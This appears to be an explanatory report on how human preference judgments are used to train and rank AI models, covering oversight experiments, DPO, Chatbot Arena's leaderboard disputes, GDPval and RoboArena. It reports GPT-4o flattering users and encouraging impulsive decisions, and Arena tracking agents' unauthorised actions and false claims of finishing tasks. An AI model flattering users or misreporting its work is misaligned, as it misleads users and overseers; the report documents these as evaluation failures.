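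Experiments with written critiques also had mixed results. Critiques from AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but some critiques described problems that didn't exist. Elasky and colleagues also cite a finding that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise, so it isn't clear whether judging gets easier or harder as models improve. A 2025 study of four oversight games found that oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, even with debate.

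Breaking a task into parts is the approach whose testing is least relevant to human judges. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) trained a model on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. An expert split each question into simpler ones, copies of the model answered those, and the model learned from the combined answers. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

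The "expert" was a short program, because the researchers already knew how to divide each task. They say the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks this way, which Yudkowsky doubts.

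## How well have preference comparisons chosen between real systems?

When developers use human preferences to choose a training method or a model to release, we can check the choice only if somebody has also measured quality in another way. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is an early case with such a measurement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3, which had learned to continue text, with versions trained further on human preferences. About 40 contractors judged the models' responses, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and even preferred one with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

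OpenAI then made InstructGPT the default for its customers. A separate test, TruthfulQA, supported the decision. On its questions, which invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on customers' prompts but worse on some standard tests of reading and translation.

### Do models learn the preferences they train on?

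InstructGPT used RLHF, which relies on a separate scoring model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most models trained in these ways gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs from common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models got 40–42% of pairs right, or 53–54% after adjusting for answer length. With perfect training, the typical figure would have been between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment.

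Part of the explanation is that DPO measures progress relative to the original model. Suppose the original model makes the rejected answer e^c times as probable as the preferred one. The loss on that pair starts at log 2, about 0.69, and the order flips only when the loss falls to

−log σ(βc)

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss has to fall to 0.31. With c = 50, it has to fall below 0.007. Gaps of that size are easy to reach with long answers, because every extra word lowers a text's probability, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs did have much longer answers. In one training run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the model began to overfit.

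A model can write better answers without ranking other people's answers correctly, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together, but later accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A developer who picked the version with the best ranking accuracy would therefore have released one whose answers GPT-4 rated worse than an earlier version's.

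### Which training method raises the win rate most?

In 2025, Zhang and Ranganath, who had also worked on that study, compared the three methods by win rate. They first worked out what each could achieve in theory, and found that imitation has a maximum win rate it can reach.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question equally often, and the judge always ranks them in the same order. Against a random answer from the same model, the best one wins 5/6 of the time, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/6, with ties counting half. If we draw random pairs and keep the winners, 5/9 of them are the best answer, 3/9 the middle one and 1/9 the worst. A model that imitates these winners perfectly beats the original 65% of the time:

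5/9 × 5/6 + 3/9 × 1/2 + 1/9 × 1/6 = 0.65

In general, the win rate against the original model is

½ + 2 × the variance of the answers' win rates, averaged over inputs

A model trained to imitate the winners of pairwise comparisons can't beat the original model more than two thirds of the time, however many comparisons the developer collects. If the original model's answers are all equally good, imitating the winners doesn't improve on them. A stricter filter, or another round with fresh answers, could exceed this limit.

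RLHF has no such ceiling, and its objective is a form of win rate if the judge fits the Bradley–Terry model. But DPO's loss can improve while the win rate gets worse, which helps explain what Chen and colleagues saw. In theory, then, RLHF should rank first and imitation last.

The experiments didn't follow that order. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two public sets of conversations. Imitation did about as well as the theory predicted, and so did DPO when training kept the model close to its starting point. RLHF fell well short of its potential. Replacing its learned scores with the preferences of the judge that later evaluated it made the result even worse, so errors in the learned scores weren't the main problem.

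They then tried 72 versions of direct win-rate training, varying which of three functions was used inside the average, the source of the preferences and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Measured win rates against the original model ran from 34% to 70%, and 19 of the 72 were below 50%. None of the three functions was consistently best. The training loss, a sign of how well the optimisation had gone, predicted the win rate far better than any design choice.

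They advise running the training several times and choosing between saved versions by win rate instead of loss. Other researchers have meanwhile moved towards collecting new comparisons on the model's own answers during training, which Chen and colleagues' results also support.

In their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained an AI judge on each dataset, then used it both to relabel all the preferences and to measure the win rates. This is a fair way to test whether a method reaches its target, but no people judged the models, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen the same winner. The model was also tiny by current standards, so the three methods may rank differently on the systems that companies now release.

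### How does Chatbot Arena compare models?

Chatbot Arena compares finished models. Visitors type any prompt and can vote for either model, a tie or "both are bad". If they can't decide, they can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and filters out conversations that mention names such as Claude or OpenAI.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The site didn't pair models uniformly at random. They designed a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote would most reduce uncertainty, and gave more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs to compensate. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule did to estimate the win rates with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate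 the Bradley–Terry scores.

To check the voters' judgment, the researchers gave 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models to experts, graduate students at Berkeley. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with an expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | Its win rate among experts |
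|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73–78% | 90% | 81% | 87–89% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74–83% | 79% | 76% | 83–89% |

Voters and experts chose the same winner, but the experts preferred it more often. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

The paper describes the agreement between voters and experts as high, but it is less impressive when one model wins so often. If both groups had picked GPT-4-Turbo at the rates in the table without looking at the answers, they would still have agreed 67–75% of the time. The check also used models far apart in quality, so it supports the broad order of the leaderboard more than the order of the models at the top, where developers compete.

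Chiang and colleagues expected most of the voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and they noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety. The site later became LMArena and, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, took the name Arena on 28 January 2026. It claimed more than 5 million monthly users when it announced the new name, and has since reported more than 10 million, along with over 82 million total votes and annualized revenue of $100 million.

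### Did some developers get an unfair advantage?

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused the site of favouring a few large companies. It drew on 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with a revised abstract.

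The first complaint was that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site from January to March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

Publishing only the best result produces the selection error described earlier. To measure it, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

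LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit was also disputed. The paper's summary says that testing 10 versions could raise the best score by about 100 points, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures come from simulations. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

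We can roughly estimate the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of at least 6 points. The best of 27 equally good versions should score about two standard errors too high, or 13 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons with an equally good version. This estimate is close to the operators' figure and far below 100 points.

But a developer's versions usually aren't equally good. They may differ in tone, length or formatting, and developers can use private tests to find out which one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It is a benefit if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but if they aren't, the developer that runs the most private tests learns the most about pleasing voters.

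### Who got the data?

The second complaint was that large companies received far more of the visitors' prompts and votes, which they could use for training. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies took part in 34% of all battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

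LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because this improves visitors' experience. It also objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement arises because the paper counts models whose weights anyone can download separately from models that are fully open source. Its estimates for the two groups, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%.

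To test whether the data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The lack of improvement elsewhere is the more worrying finding, because it suggests that a model can rise in this kind of ranking without becoming much more useful for anything else.

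The researchers also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and listed only 47 as retired. If old and new models are rarely compared directly, their relative scores depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

Private tests and unequal data would distort a ranking even if every voter cared only about accuracy. These findings therefore don't establish that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, although *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, draws that conclusion from them. The experiments on flattery, length and confident wording are better evidence for it.

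### What happened with Llama 4?

Meta's Llama 4 shows how private versions can mislead people who rely on the leaderboard. In early April 2025, its Maverick model reached second place, which confused users who thought it was worse than lower-ranked models. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the leaderboard may have been slightly different from the one they could use. Meta had "optimized" the leaderboard version "for conversationality".

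TechCrunch later reported that the released version ranked 32nd on the site. The voters may have judged both versions accurately, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because it had ranked second got a different policy from the one the voters had ranked there.

### Which rules changed?

LMArena said its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old wording hadn't made this clear.

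In a policy dated 8 September 2025, LMArena (2025) committed to treating the score of any model tested privately before its release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also committed to listing retired models publicly and to having at least 20% of battles involve only publicly available models.

Collecting new votes on the winning version removes most of the luck from its score. The two strongest recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to testing about three versions at a time. The leaderboard's policy didn't adopt either one. Developers can still try many versions, withdraw the losers without publishing their scores, and receive conversation data from the tests.

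Since May 2026, the site's leaderboards have also included votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These chats contain longer and harder prompts, but they introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them, much as it does with style.

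Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A leaderboard it launched in June 2026 uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. Measures of behaviour can also be flawed. One score originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September. In October, it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A person comparing two finished results could easily miss these failures.

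### Why did OpenAI withdraw an update that users liked?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users. The model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May 2025. Before the release, it had tried the new version on a small number of users' everyday requests. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the product. These results favoured the update, as did the company's automatic tests.

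Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't specifically identify flattery, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the model despite this vague warning because the numbers were encouraging, and later called this the wrong decision.

The new version's training had also included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. So the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. Testing how often the model endorsed bad plans would have been a more independent check.

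OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

A tester's vague objection to an update is a good reason to run a specific test before release. Such a test would have been much easier for OpenAI than withdrawing the update. One case can't show that experts should overrule users, though. We would also need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

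### Can professionals judge AI work more reliably?

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, relies on experienced professionals instead of everyday users. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and require finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and others from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

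Two graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with a human 66% of the time. Neither rate is higher than the agreement between experts on Chatbot Arena's answers, but these tasks are much harder to judge and the work is often closer in quality.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. These figures count a tie as a full success, so they are higher than a win rate that counts a tie as half. For example, if a tenth of Claude's comparisons were ties, its win rate would have been 42.6%.

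GDPval ranks AI systems only by comparing their work with the human's, so it doesn't directly test which of two systems people would prefer. Companies mostly use the results to describe progress, and the test doesn't lead to a decision about which model to release.

Professionals preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work overall. In OpenAI's analysis, it stood out for the appearance of its work, such as the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Appearance matters in a sales presentation, but a hospital choosing a system to write care plans would probably want the more accurate one despite the overall result.

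### What can robot trials add?

For RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues tested seven general-purpose policies that control the same type of robot arm. For each trial, a central server picked two policies at random. The evaluator wrote an instruction and ran one policy, then the other. Evaluators saw only the addresses of the computers running the policies, so they didn't know which policies they were judging.

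They then say which attempt they preferred, explain why in writing, and score each attempt's progress from 0 to 100. The reference ranking described earlier comes from the average progress scores, and the preference rankings agreed with it well.

The progress scores are a more independent check than a second round of votes, because progress depends on what the robot did. They aren't fully independent, since the same evaluators gave them. The researchers also didn't test what happens when an evaluator lies.

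RoboArena also distributes its trials differently from Chatbot Arena. A research group earns one comparison for its own policies each time it runs one for the network, and some universities donate trials to groups without a robot. This should make it harder for a rich developer to get most of the data just by entering many versions, though the developer could still pay people to run more trials. Before a new policy joins, a trained evaluator tests it in several scenes, ready to stop it if it might damage the equipment, so the ranking isn't needed as a safety test.

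Evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Speed is an advantage in a robot that folds laundry, but a progress score doesn't measure it. Confident movement may only look better, so the progress score is a useful check on the preference.
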